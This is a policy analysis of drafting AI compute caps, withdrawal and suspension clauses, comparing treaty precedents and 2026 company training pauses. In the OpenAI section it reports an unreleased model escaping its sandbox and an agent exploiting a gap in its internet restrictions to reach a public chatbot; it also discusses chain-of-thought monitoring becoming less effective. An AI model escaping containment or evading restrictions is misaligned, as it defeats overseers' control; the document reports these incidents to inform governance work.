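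Companies can also concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision. A drafter can't prevent that, but can require the decision to be made some months before the term ends, so that governments don't have to rush it.

### Conditions that someone can game

Suppose the cap ends after 12 months without a serious AI-related incident. Someone who wants to keep the cap could cause an incident, as Finke points out. A developer that wants to end it has an incentive to hide incidents or blame the user.

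According to Finke, the AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks and incidents, recorded 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A condition requiring no incidents would probably never be met, and one requiring no *serious* incidents would lead to arguments about severity and cause. Finke notes that it may be unclear whether to attribute harm to an AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer, so his "high" score for verifiability seems generous.

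A year without incidents among models trained with fewer than 10^27 operations is also weak evidence of what a model trained with 10^28 would do. A and B would do better to meet after a serious incident, but not raise the cap just because no incidents occurred.

A global AI development project has a different weakness as a condition for ending the agreement. If a particular state must join the project before the agreement can end, that state can keep the cap in place by staying out.

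### Why states choose short terms

States often agree to short terms, even though these can look half-hearted. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that the typical agreement was finite. More than 80% of economic agreements had an end date, as did just over half of environmental ones (Koremenos 2020, *The Continent of International Law*).

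In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) argues that states set finite terms mainly because of uncertainty. They often cannot predict how an agreement will work or who will gain most from it, and a finite term lets them renegotiate once they know. Her example is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas to support prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers with fast-growing output wanted flexibility. Both groups could accept the quotas for a limited period because they would then renegotiate. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one, but the cooperation continued.

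State B could be in the position of the African producers. If its developers are behind but catching up, B may accept a 12-month cap but would refuse a ten-year one, fearing that it would make A's lead permanent. Koremenos also points out that the coffee agreements arguably required more of their members than the open-ended international convention on racial discrimination, so a long term does not prove a serious commitment.

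*Contracting around International Uncertainty*, an earlier article by Koremenos, finds that states use finite terms more when they face greater uncertainty and are more averse to risk, and less when such terms are costly. A and B would only have to renegotiate with each other, so a finite term should cost them fairly little.

Renegotiation helps only if the parties have learned something. In the formal model from *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, "noise", or variation in outcomes, makes states less likely to want to renegotiate. If models improve sharply during the 12 months, A and B may not know whether the cap was too high, a developer cheated, or someone discovered a better training method. To tell these causes apart, they need to start collecting evidence on the first day.

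Koremenos's research explains why states can agree on short terms and keep to them, but it does not show that short terms are enough for safety. Governments could correct a bad coffee quota in the next agreement, but they might not be able to undo the harm from a dangerous model.

### Six months with Iran

The 2013 interim nuclear deal with Iran is a useful precedent for a short, renewable limit on a dangerous technology. Iran and six powers (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia and China) adopted the deal, called the Joint Plan of Action, in Geneva on 24 November. Its first step was to last six months, "renewable by mutual consent", while the parties negotiated a comprehensive agreement. They aimed to conclude that agreement and begin carrying it out within a year.

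The six months began on 20 January 2014. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and agreed to dilute or convert its stock enriched to nearly 20%, which it could have turned into weapons material much faster than less enriched uranium. It also allowed inspectors daily access to its main enrichment sites. In return, the six powers eased some sanctions and released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen funds in instalments. The parties extended the arrangement in July and November 2014, and several times by a few days in the summer of 2015. They reached the final deal on 14 July 2015, and the interim measures continued until it took effect in January 2016, almost two years after they began.

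The instalments gave Iran a reason to keep complying, since it could not collect all the money at the start and leave. A and B could similarly release export licences for chips every quarter.

The interim deal also limited how much Iran could gain by prolonging the talks. Iran could continue enriching uranium to 5%, but it had to convert the newly enriched uranium into a form less suited to further enrichment, so that its stock in the more usable form would not grow over the six months. It could also continue its existing centrifuge research. A simple compute cap leaves a larger gap, because developers can find better algorithms throughout the term and use them immediately.

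### What a fixed cap is worth later

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. Suppose the number they need falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years, a run at a cap of *C* operations is worth:

*C* × *g*^*t* of today's operations.

If *g* is 3, a run at A and B's cap of 10^27 operations will, after 12 months, be equivalent to a run of 3 × 10^27 operations today. The table shows the multiple for longer periods.

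| Time since the start | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 | 6 |
| 3 years | 27 | 216 |
| 5 years | 243 | 7,776 |
| 7 years | 2,187 | 279,936 |

After five years, a run at the cap would be equivalent to 2.4 × 10^29 operations today if *g* is 3, or 7.8 × 10^30 if *g* is 6. Finke's proposed agreement would last seven years, including its extension. He acknowledges that a compute limit does not stop AI development, because algorithms and data continue to improve.

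The cap still slows progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If *g* is 3 and both trends continue, the effective size of those runs grows about 15-fold a year without a cap. A developer already at the cap gets only the threefold gain from algorithms.

### How certain is *g*?

The figure of 3 comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It relies on a study of past progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study. If *g* is only 2, after five years the cap will allow as much as a cap 32 times larger would today.

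In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. This let them compare models that had never taken the same test and estimate how quickly the computing power needed for a given capability had fallen. Their central estimate was a factor of about 6, but the range ran from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. They also assumed that one number can describe a model's capability, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

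Progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing power, to the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which most language models now use. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between model size and training data. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the necessary operations 7.2-fold, about two years of ordinary progress. A constant annual rate could therefore be badly wrong in any particular year.

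A cap might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, about 2.7-fold a year, with the gain developers would have had at small scale. At 10^16 operations, the gain could be only 20-fold over the decade, about 1.35-fold a year. If many improvements help only in ever larger runs, a cap will prevent developers from finding or using some of them.

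But A and B should not count on that. Their cap of 10^27 operations is far above the small scales at which the gains were lowest, and X can still run thousands of experiments below it. A developer that cannot improve its models by using more operations also has a stronger reason to look for better algorithms. No one has observed a binding cap on frontier training, so any estimate of the net effect is a guess.

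### What a declining cap would need

To keep the effective limit constant, A and B would have to divide the cap by *g* every year. If *g* is 3, the cap would fall from 10^27 to about 3.3 × 10^26 after one year and 4.1 × 10^24 after five. If *g* is 6, it would fall to about 1.7 × 10^26 after one year and 1.3 × 10^23 after five.

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. After five years of decline at the slower rate, A and B would have to prohibit any training run larger than that one. Far more companies could afford to exceed that limit than a limit of 10^27 operations, so the inspectors would have much more to watch.

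The parties would also have to keep measuring *g*. They could fix a set of tests at the start and check each year how few operations a developer needs to train a model that passes. But a developer that has found a more efficient method will want to hide it, because reporting it would lower everyone's cap. An estimate based only on public models would be too low and probably out of date.

Setting the whole schedule in advance avoids that problem but makes errors compound. If A and B lower the cap by a factor of 3 each year and the true rate is 6, the effective limit after five years will be 32 times what they intended. If the true rate is 2, it will be less than a seventh of what they intended. A fixed schedule therefore needs a correction procedure and a default for when the parties disagree. It also needs a rule for models that a developer trained lawfully before the cap fell. A and B could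 allow continued use of these models but count any further training towards the new limit.

Monitoring would have to reach smaller groups of chips too. Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting clusters equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. If that threshold had to fall threefold every year, it would be less than one chip after three years. They conclude that an agreement must also restrict research into better algorithms. This would slow the decay directly, but it is much more intrusive than counting operations, and they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

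For a 12-month agreement, a fixed cap is probably good enough. It would lose value by a factor of roughly 2 to 6, but A and B would not have to agree on *g* before they start. If they extend the agreement, they should lower the cap at the start of the extension.

### Where four months' notice comes from

A notice period is the time between announcing withdrawal and being free of the commitment. Finke bases his on how quickly a rival could build a data centre. In his scenario, a state outside the agreement has enough chips for a training run at the limit and has just begun building a data centre to house them. He wants the signatories to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. In the data he uses, the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed build of a frontier facility took about four, so he chooses four months.

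The calculation therefore gives a maximum notice period, which benefits a state that wants to leave. If A detects the construction on the first day and gives notice immediately, A and the outsider will be free to start large runs at about the same time. If A detects the construction two months late, A starts two months behind, although better methods might make up the difference. Finke adds that construction could become faster and that reliable monitoring of chips would change the calculation. Algorithmic progress also matters, since it would let an outsider match the same model with a smaller data centre.

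The states that remain usually want a longer notice period. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises the theory that a right to leave works as insurance and encourages states to join, while a long notice period makes sudden, opportunistic exits less likely. A four-month notice period is fairly short; Finke places it at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Koremenos and a co-author studied.

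### Two draft treaties without an end date

The MIRI researchers' draft and Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) both prohibit training above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of A and B's cap, and neither sets an end date. Both let a state leave if it "decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, so the state itself determines whether the condition for leaving is met.

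| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Unlimited | No end date | Five years, plus two |
| Review | Conference every three years | Conference at least once a year | Decision after five years |
| Lifting the limit | Suggested conditions, details left open | New agency finds compelling evidence of safety | Conditions written during the term |
| Notice | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
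| Duty on leaving | Give up or disable large chip clusters | Explain the extraordinary events | Cite extraordinary events |

A state leaving the MIRI researchers' treaty would have to spend its 12 months of notice helping the other parties ensure it could not train dangerous AI afterwards. It would remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could respond with sabotage or even military action. Scher and colleagues say these withdrawal duties go beyond the precedents they found. A state that wanted to leave to train larger models would gain almost nothing by following the procedure, so it might break the treaty instead or never join.

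Finke differs from Scher and colleagues at MIRI partly because they make different assumptions about what outsiders could do. Scher and colleagues want a coalition strong enough to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, including in states that never signed. With such a coalition, a signatory would not need a quick exit to keep up with a rival. Finke assumes that some outsiders could catch up, and says he would not recommend a withdrawal clause if there were none.

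Miotti's annual conference suits a fixed compute threshold better than a three-year interval does, because the threshold could become 27 to 216 times weaker in three years. The MIRI draft partly makes up for this by letting a technical body adjust thresholds between conferences, subject to a veto by an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. Miotti's treaty lets an international agency lift the limit, but it only commits states to negotiate the agency's creation. If those negotiations fail, nobody will be able to certify that the condition for lifting the limit has been met, although the states could still agree to amend the treaty.

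The suggested conditions for lifting the MIRI limits include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus on methods for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short. A drafter who agrees will consider any fixed end date dangerous. But a government that doubts the risk is more likely to sign a five-year treaty than one that could last for decades.

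### Term, review and notice clauses for States A and B

The invented agreement already has a start clause as Article 6. The next three articles could read:

> **Article 7: Term**
> 1. This Agreement ends at the end of 29 February 2028, or earlier if a treaty that expressly replaces it enters into force between the Parties.
> 2. If this Agreement has entered into force, the Parties may extend it in writing before it ends, by up to six months at a time, but not beyond 28 February 2029.
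> 3. For any Training Run that begins during an extension, the limit is 3 × 10^26 Operations unless the Parties agree in writing on another figure.
> 4. For six months after this Agreement ends, each Party shall notify the other at least 30 days before any Training Run above 10^27 Operations begins or resumes under its jurisdiction.
>
> **Article 8: Review**
> 1. Each Party shall appoint three experts to a Technical Group by 31 March 2027.
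> 2. By 1 September and 1 December 2027, the Group shall report the smallest number of Operations with which any developer is known to have trained a model that passes the tests in the Annex.
> 3. By 1 December 2027, the Group shall also propose conditions for relaxing the limit in a permanent treaty.
> 4. The Parties shall meet within 30 days of each report. The limit changes only if both agree in writing.
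>
> **Article 9: Withdrawal**
> 1. A Party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Agreement have jeopardised its supreme interests. It shall describe those events in a written notice to the other Party.
> 2. Withdrawal takes effect four months after the other Party receives the notice. Until then, this Agreement applies in full.
> 3. Withdrawal does not affect responsibility for earlier breaches.

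Under Article 7, the cap ends by default, which favours the party that wants to train larger models. A and B accept this because they want a short commitment that both will sign. The lower limit for an extension roughly offsets a year of progress at *g* = 3. A developer could avoid the lower limit by starting a run in February 2028, but the original limit of 10^27 would still apply to that run. Paragraph 4 cannot prevent a rush after the last day, but it gives the other state a month's warning.

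The Annex should use tests that a model trained with a known number of operations can barely pass in March 2027. If the same performance takes half as many operations by September, the Group can roughly estimate *g* (about 4 a year). The members should keep the questions secret so that developers can't train models specifically to pass them. The December deadline leaves almost three months to decide on an extension.

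The right to withdraw is useful only for the first eight months, because notice given after October 2027 will not take effect before the agreement's end date. Article 9 preserves responsibility for past breaches, so A could not allow a prohibited run in June and escape the consequences by giving notice in July. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) describes this continuing responsibility.

A and B must also revise the start clause, which they drafted without these articles. They should add Articles 7 to 9 to the list that applies provisionally from 1 March 2027 and require four months' notice to end provisional application. Without that notice period, either state could bypass Article 9 by ending provisional application immediately.

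Developer X needs to add only one sentence to its pledge:

> X may end this commitment early only by publishing its decision and its reasons at least 60 days before it takes effect.

X should avoid the phrase "extraordinary events", since a company could treat a disappointing quarter as one. It should also avoid naming a rival's larger run as a reason to leave, because of the antitrust risk. Even if the sentence appears in a published safety framework, X could amend it and delete the notice period, so anyone relying on the 60 days' notice should ask X to promise it in a contract.

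## Suspending a decision to train or deploy

Developer X paused a larger training run when it signed its pledge, and the clauses drafted so far do not specify what happens to that run once the cap ends. On 1 March 2028, the day after the cap ends, X could start the run immediately, ask someone for permission, or keep waiting. Several of the pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 are similarly unclear about what happens to the suspended work afterwards.

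### The parts of a suspension

A drafter has five things to settle:

- *The decision on hold.* Starting a training run, using the finished model inside the company and releasing it to the public are separate decisions. A developer can suspend one and go ahead with the others.
- *What may continue.* This usually includes safety work and often includes smaller experiments.
- *Who can lift the suspension.* It may be the developer, a regulator, an outside evaluator or several of them together.
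- *The evidence.* The person who decides needs to know what would justify restarting.
- *The default.* This is what happens if that person does nothing.

It is easy to overlook what happens to a suspension if no one acts. It may stay in place until someone with authority lifts it, or end automatically on a set day unless it is extended. American drug regulation uses both defaults. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days, after which it may begin if the agency has not objected. But if the FDA imposes a "clinical hold", the trial cannot go ahead until the agency notifies the company that it may.

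The default determines who benefits from delay. If a training run stays suspended until it is approved, an official who wants to prolong the suspension only has to avoid deciding. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, while it worked out a policy. It set no end date and lifted the pause more than three years later, in December 2017. Delay by the regulator helps the developer when the run can resume unless the suspension is extended. The US government shutdown of autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, long enough for a 30-day review to expire before the reviewers returned to work.

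The table sorts the main AI cases by these parts.

| Case | On hold | May continue | Who can lift it | Evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | Anthropic | Its own satisfaction with safety progress | Training starts in January |
| Anthropic's 14-day bar | Using a new model for capabilities research | Alignment, safety and security work | It runs out | None | Use begins after 14 days |
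| Amodei's proposed law | The same, for much more capable models | Narrow safety exceptions | It runs out, but an agency can extend it | Left to the agency | Use begins after 60 to 90 days |
| OpenAI, August | Some late-stage training and its largest planned run | Other work | OpenAI | Its own judgement | OpenAI has since restarted |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Work on safeguards | OpenAI | Its confidence in new safeguards | The pause continues |
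| Pachocki's proposal | Training past a shared limit | Training short of the limit | Unspecified | A milestone in monitoring | The limit stays |
| US review before release | Nothing, unless the developer agrees to wait | Everything | The developer | None | Release goes ahead |

### Anthropic's two waiting periods

Anthropic's delay covers only the start of pretraining for its next model. The company continued smaller-scale internal research, which Amodei acknowledges will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. It also trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal.

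*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter piece from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and gave protection against theft of the model weights as the reason. In his essay five weeks later, Amodei added better alignment as a second reason. Both are sensible reasons to wait, but Anthropic judges for itself when its work on them is good enough, and neither sets a test that it could visibly fail.

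Reports differ on what happens if nobody makes a decision by January. In AP's account, carried by WPXI, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then, so training starts unless someone decides otherwise. Tech Trenches describes a pause that lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, which means training cannot start until someone decides it is ready. The difference matters little while Anthropic decides both whether to extend the delay and whether to start training. If Anthropic had given an outside evaluator the final say and the evaluator had not finished by January, whether the run went ahead would depend on which wording applied.

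The 14-day bar starts when Anthropic finishes training a model and ends by default, without requiring evidence and regardless of what the company has found. UA.News reports that Amodei compares the bar to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor and suggests that the period may grow. The bar gives safety staff some time with the model before it speeds up the next round of research, but if they find a serious problem on day 13, the bar will still end on schedule unless the company decides to extend it.

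The exemption is also hard to apply. If a new model helps researchers write better tests for deception, and those tests later improve the training of its successor, the work is both safety research and capabilities research. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research, but for now the company decides.

Anthropic has suspended releases too. In spring 2026 it limited its Mythos model to a small group of partners, including large technology companies and banks, and by early June it had added another 150 organisations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*. A partial release lets a developer learn how people use a model, but each new partner adds to the risk of a leak. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.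 Anthropic is now withholding some newer models from general release until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. This condition is easier to turn into a test than general satisfaction with safety because it is narrower.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in quick succession. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause covered two weeks of deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold and restarted it on 28 August.

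The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only once it was confident additional safeguards were in place. The pause followed a series of security failures, including one in which an agent in a training task exploited a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish report, contrasts the pause with Anthropic's delay, which Amodei says was not a response to any incident.

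A suspension after an incident should be easier to end properly, since the developer can at least check that it has fixed the fault. But "additional safeguards" could mean one repaired filter or a new way of running every experiment, and OpenAI left that decision to itself. After the company's essay of 30 November, Webtekno still found it unclear whether the pause was in force. Anyone relying on the pause would therefore have to ask OpenAI whether it had ended, though the company could easily have committed to announcing the restart.

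### A wait that the law would impose

The longer wait in Amodei's proposed law also ends automatically after 60 to 90 days unless an agency extends it. An understaffed agency would therefore let most models through on the last day.

Amodei combines this with a rule with the opposite default. Under his fifth principle, a regulator could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if safety had not improved to match. A developer above the threshold would have to wait until it met the condition, however long that took. Diario TI notes that Amodei leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency and suggests no values. The combination is sound because every much more capable model would wait for a short period, and only those above a threshold would need approval. Without values for the thresholds, though, nobody can tell how many models would need approval.

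The existing US arrangement is much weaker. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets developers ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give officials access for up to 30 days before the planned release, and help choose "trusted partners" for early access. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that a company can decline without penalty. It also says Trump rejected a draft with a mandatory 90-day review, but The Philadelphia Inquirer says officials had described that draft as voluntary too.

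The review does not really suspend a release, because the developer chooses the date and officials who dislike what they find can only try to persuade it to wait. If the developer gives them access while it completes its own tests, the 30 days cause no delay. Those days may still be useful to the government, which can start repairing software before a model that finds the software's weaknesses goes on sale. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that vague criteria for choosing models and partners could let an administration punish companies it was in conflict with. A power to hold a release would make that worry more serious, so a drafter who wants one should put the criteria in the text.

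### Pachocki's shared thresholds

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a suspension that would start at a level of capability instead of on a date. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models predict one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its error on that token is −ln *p*. The average over a long text that the model did not see in training is the log-perplexity:

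*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), where *N* is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e^*L*.

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were guessing between two equally likely options each time. Lower values are better for both measures.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the levels at which OpenAI saw new abilities on its main evaluation set:

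| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model began answering long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | Pachocki expects more new abilities but does not know which |

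He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then agree on further limits. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having researchers or software read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Chain-of-thought monitoring may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explains in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Pachocki also expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse, and he thinks AI could bring a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

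A developer can measure perplexity throughout a training run, which makes it practical for a suspension because the developer could stop training as the model approached the limit, before it was finished. Most tests of dangerous abilities come later. Perplexity also reflects both better algorithms and more computing power, whereas the fixed compute cap in the invented agreement counts only computing power.

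A perplexity limit also has serious weaknesses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove accuracy. The score depends on the test text and on how a developer divides it into tokens, so two companies could report different figures for equally capable models. According to Webtekno, Pachocki accepts that comparison is difficult and that perplexity misses the gains from techniques such as chain-of-thought reasoning. A developer could therefore stop at the limit and then make the model considerably more capable through later training.

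Choosing the first limit is harder still. Pachocki says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level, and PYMNTS notes that he set no first limit or date. Citing Reuters, International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI followed up eight days later with *People must remain in control of the future*, which would make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor the models, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. However, UA.News finds no explanation of the government's role or of what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

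Pachocki's proposal is "off until approved", but it names no one to give the approval. The limit would formally last indefinitely, though each developer would probably decide for itself when it had reached the milestone, unless the developers appointed someone else to judge. They would also need a legal way to agree on the limit with their competitors, given the antitrust risk.

### How long is six weeks?

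These periods are easier to judge against the speed of AI progress. One common measure of progress is the length of task that a model can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every *D* days, its fractional growth over *d* days is 2^(*d*/*D*) − 1. The table uses a doubling time of four months (about 122 days), which is close to several recent estimates, as well as a slower and a faster rate.

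| Length of the wait | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5% | 8% | 17% |
| 30 days | 10% | 19% | 41% |
| Six weeks | 15% | 27% | 61% |
| 60 days | 22% | 41% | 98% |
| 90 days | 34% | 67% | 178% |

At the middle rate, a developer whose best model can handle a ten-hour task would normally have one that can handle a 12.7-hour task six weeks later. If it made no progress in those six weeks, its best model would fall about 21% short of that.

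These figures assume that growth is steady, and that the developer stops improving its models completely during the wait and then continues at the old rate without catching up. The second assumption doesn't hold in any of the AI cases. Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research, so its delay should set it back by less than 27%. Its 14-day bar affects only the newest model, and researchers can keep using the previous one, so 8% is also an upper limit. Task length is also an imperfect measure of danger, since a model might acquire one hazardous skill while its average performance barely changes.

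The true rate could be higher for a particular company. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

If Anthropic trained three frontier-advancing models in a year, its 14-day bars would total 42 days, the same as the minimum delay to pretraining. Three 90-day waits would total about nine months. A drafter should therefore consider how often a wait will apply as well as how long it lasts.

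### Does a self-judged pause cost anything?

Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic gave up very little. The company set both the original date and the new one, and it will decide when it is ready. It also kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the company's shares began trading. Anthropic had not yet promised customers anything from the delayed run. WPXI reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the newsletter concedes that funds tracking MSCI's indexes had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

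The reply is that a frontier developer's main asset is its lead over its rivals, and that six weeks is substantial by Amodei's estimate of those leads. If Anthropic were three months ahead of an American rival, six weeks would be almost half of its lead. Against a Chinese rival six to twelve months behind, it would be roughly an eighth to a quarter. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches. OpenAI makes a similar claim about its September pause. Brockman told Business Today that the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint after the Hugging Face incident.

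The lost time is probably real. Anthropic disclosed the delay in a prospectus, where a false statement could have made it liable, and even Tech Trenches believes it moved something. The size of the loss is much less certain, because the estimates come from executives who benefit from appearing to make sacrifices. It also depends on details they have not given, such as whether the chips and data for the new run were ready in November. If the run was going to be late anyway, the company lost nothing by calling the delay a pause.

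But the more important part of the objection concerns who decides, and a developer's willingness to make sacrifices does not answer it. A developer can give up six valuable weeks and still restart too early. When its lead is shrinking, the pressure to restart is greatest and its judgement about safety is least reliable. thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but sees no explanation of how Amodei would recognise that the company could no longer build AI safely. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

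A developer can reduce the problem without waiting for a law. It can write down the test for restarting before the pause begins, when it does not yet know whether it will pass, or let somebody outside management decide when to restart. Outsiders would still need records to confirm that the pause took place.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

States have relied on self-judged suspensions before, with much higher stakes. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just completed a large series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing if the United States and the United Kingdom did the same. That August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva. He would renew the suspension each year if an inspection system was working and the parties were making progress on arms control. Britain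 made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, and then all three stopped.

No treaty set the terms of the suspension, and the two governments soon took different positions on resuming tests. Eisenhower extended the American suspension to the end of 1959, although no inspection system existed, and then let it lapse. The United States considered itself free to test from January 1960 but promised to announce any resumption in advance. The Soviet government had said that it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did.

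The moratorium was equally unclear about what each side could continue doing. From 1960, American scientists at Los Alamos ran experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy. Their government did not count these as weapons tests. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, citing French tests and Western military preparations. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and more than 50 by early November, including the most powerful ever detonated. It had clearly been preparing for months. The United States responded with an underground test on 15 September but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962.

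The moratorium kept three rivals from testing for almost three years without a court or an inspector, so informal suspensions can work. But its ending favoured the side that had prepared in secret. A training suspension could end the same way, with State A beginning a very large run on the day it announces the suspension is over. The 30 days' notice in Article 7(4) would warn State B but might not give it enough time to respond.

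### Suspended export controls since November 2025

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, the United States and China also suspended some of their newest export controls for a year from 10 November. The United States suspended a September rule that extended trade restrictions on listed companies to any business in which they owned at least half. China suspended the controls it had announced on 9 October, which covered rare earths, battery materials and related technology. It separately suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026. The two governments extended the suspensions in 2026.

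Older controls still applied. Exporters needed Chinese licences for several rare earths that Beijing had restricted in April 2025, so a company that read only the word "suspended" could have shipped goods illegally.

Because each government had suspended a restriction, the controls would return if nobody acted. The US rule would restore the suspended text automatically after a year. Neither side had to draft a new measure to put pressure on the other, and both had a reason to keep talking as the end of the suspension approached.

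A and B could borrow this structure. Each could pass a permanent ban on training runs above 10^27 operations, then suspend it for three months at a time while their talks went well. If the talks collapsed, the ban would return automatically. This is more cautious than a temporary cap, but probably harder to get through a legislature.

### A suspension clause for States A and B

The invented agreement needs a rule for X's run and any others that developers have put on hold:

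> **Article 10: Suspended Runs.** By 31 March 2027, each Party shall give the other a list of the Training Runs above 10^27 Operations that developers under its jurisdiction have put on hold because of this Agreement ("Suspended Runs"). While this Agreement applies, each Party shall ensure that no developer carries out any part of a Suspended Run. Developers may continue safety research, preparation, and Training Runs within the limit. The Parties may release a Suspended Run early only by a joint written decision, and a Party's silence does not count as consent. Before they decide, the Technical Group shall report on how securely the developer protects its model weights and whether it can monitor its most capable existing model. For six months after the term in Article 7 runs out, whether or not this Agreement has entered into force, each Party shall ensure that no Training Run above 10^27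 Operations begins or resumes until 30 days after the notice required by Article 7(4). If the other Party objects in writing within those 30 days and gives reasons, the wait lasts a further 60 days. A Party may object only once to each run.

During the term, X cannot start its run until both states approve it. After the term, X can start once a waiting period ends, and B can extend that period only once. If A gives notice on 31 January 2028 and B does not respond, X can start on 1 March. If B objects, X has to wait until 30 April, 90 days after the notice, which matches the upper end of Amodei's proposal.

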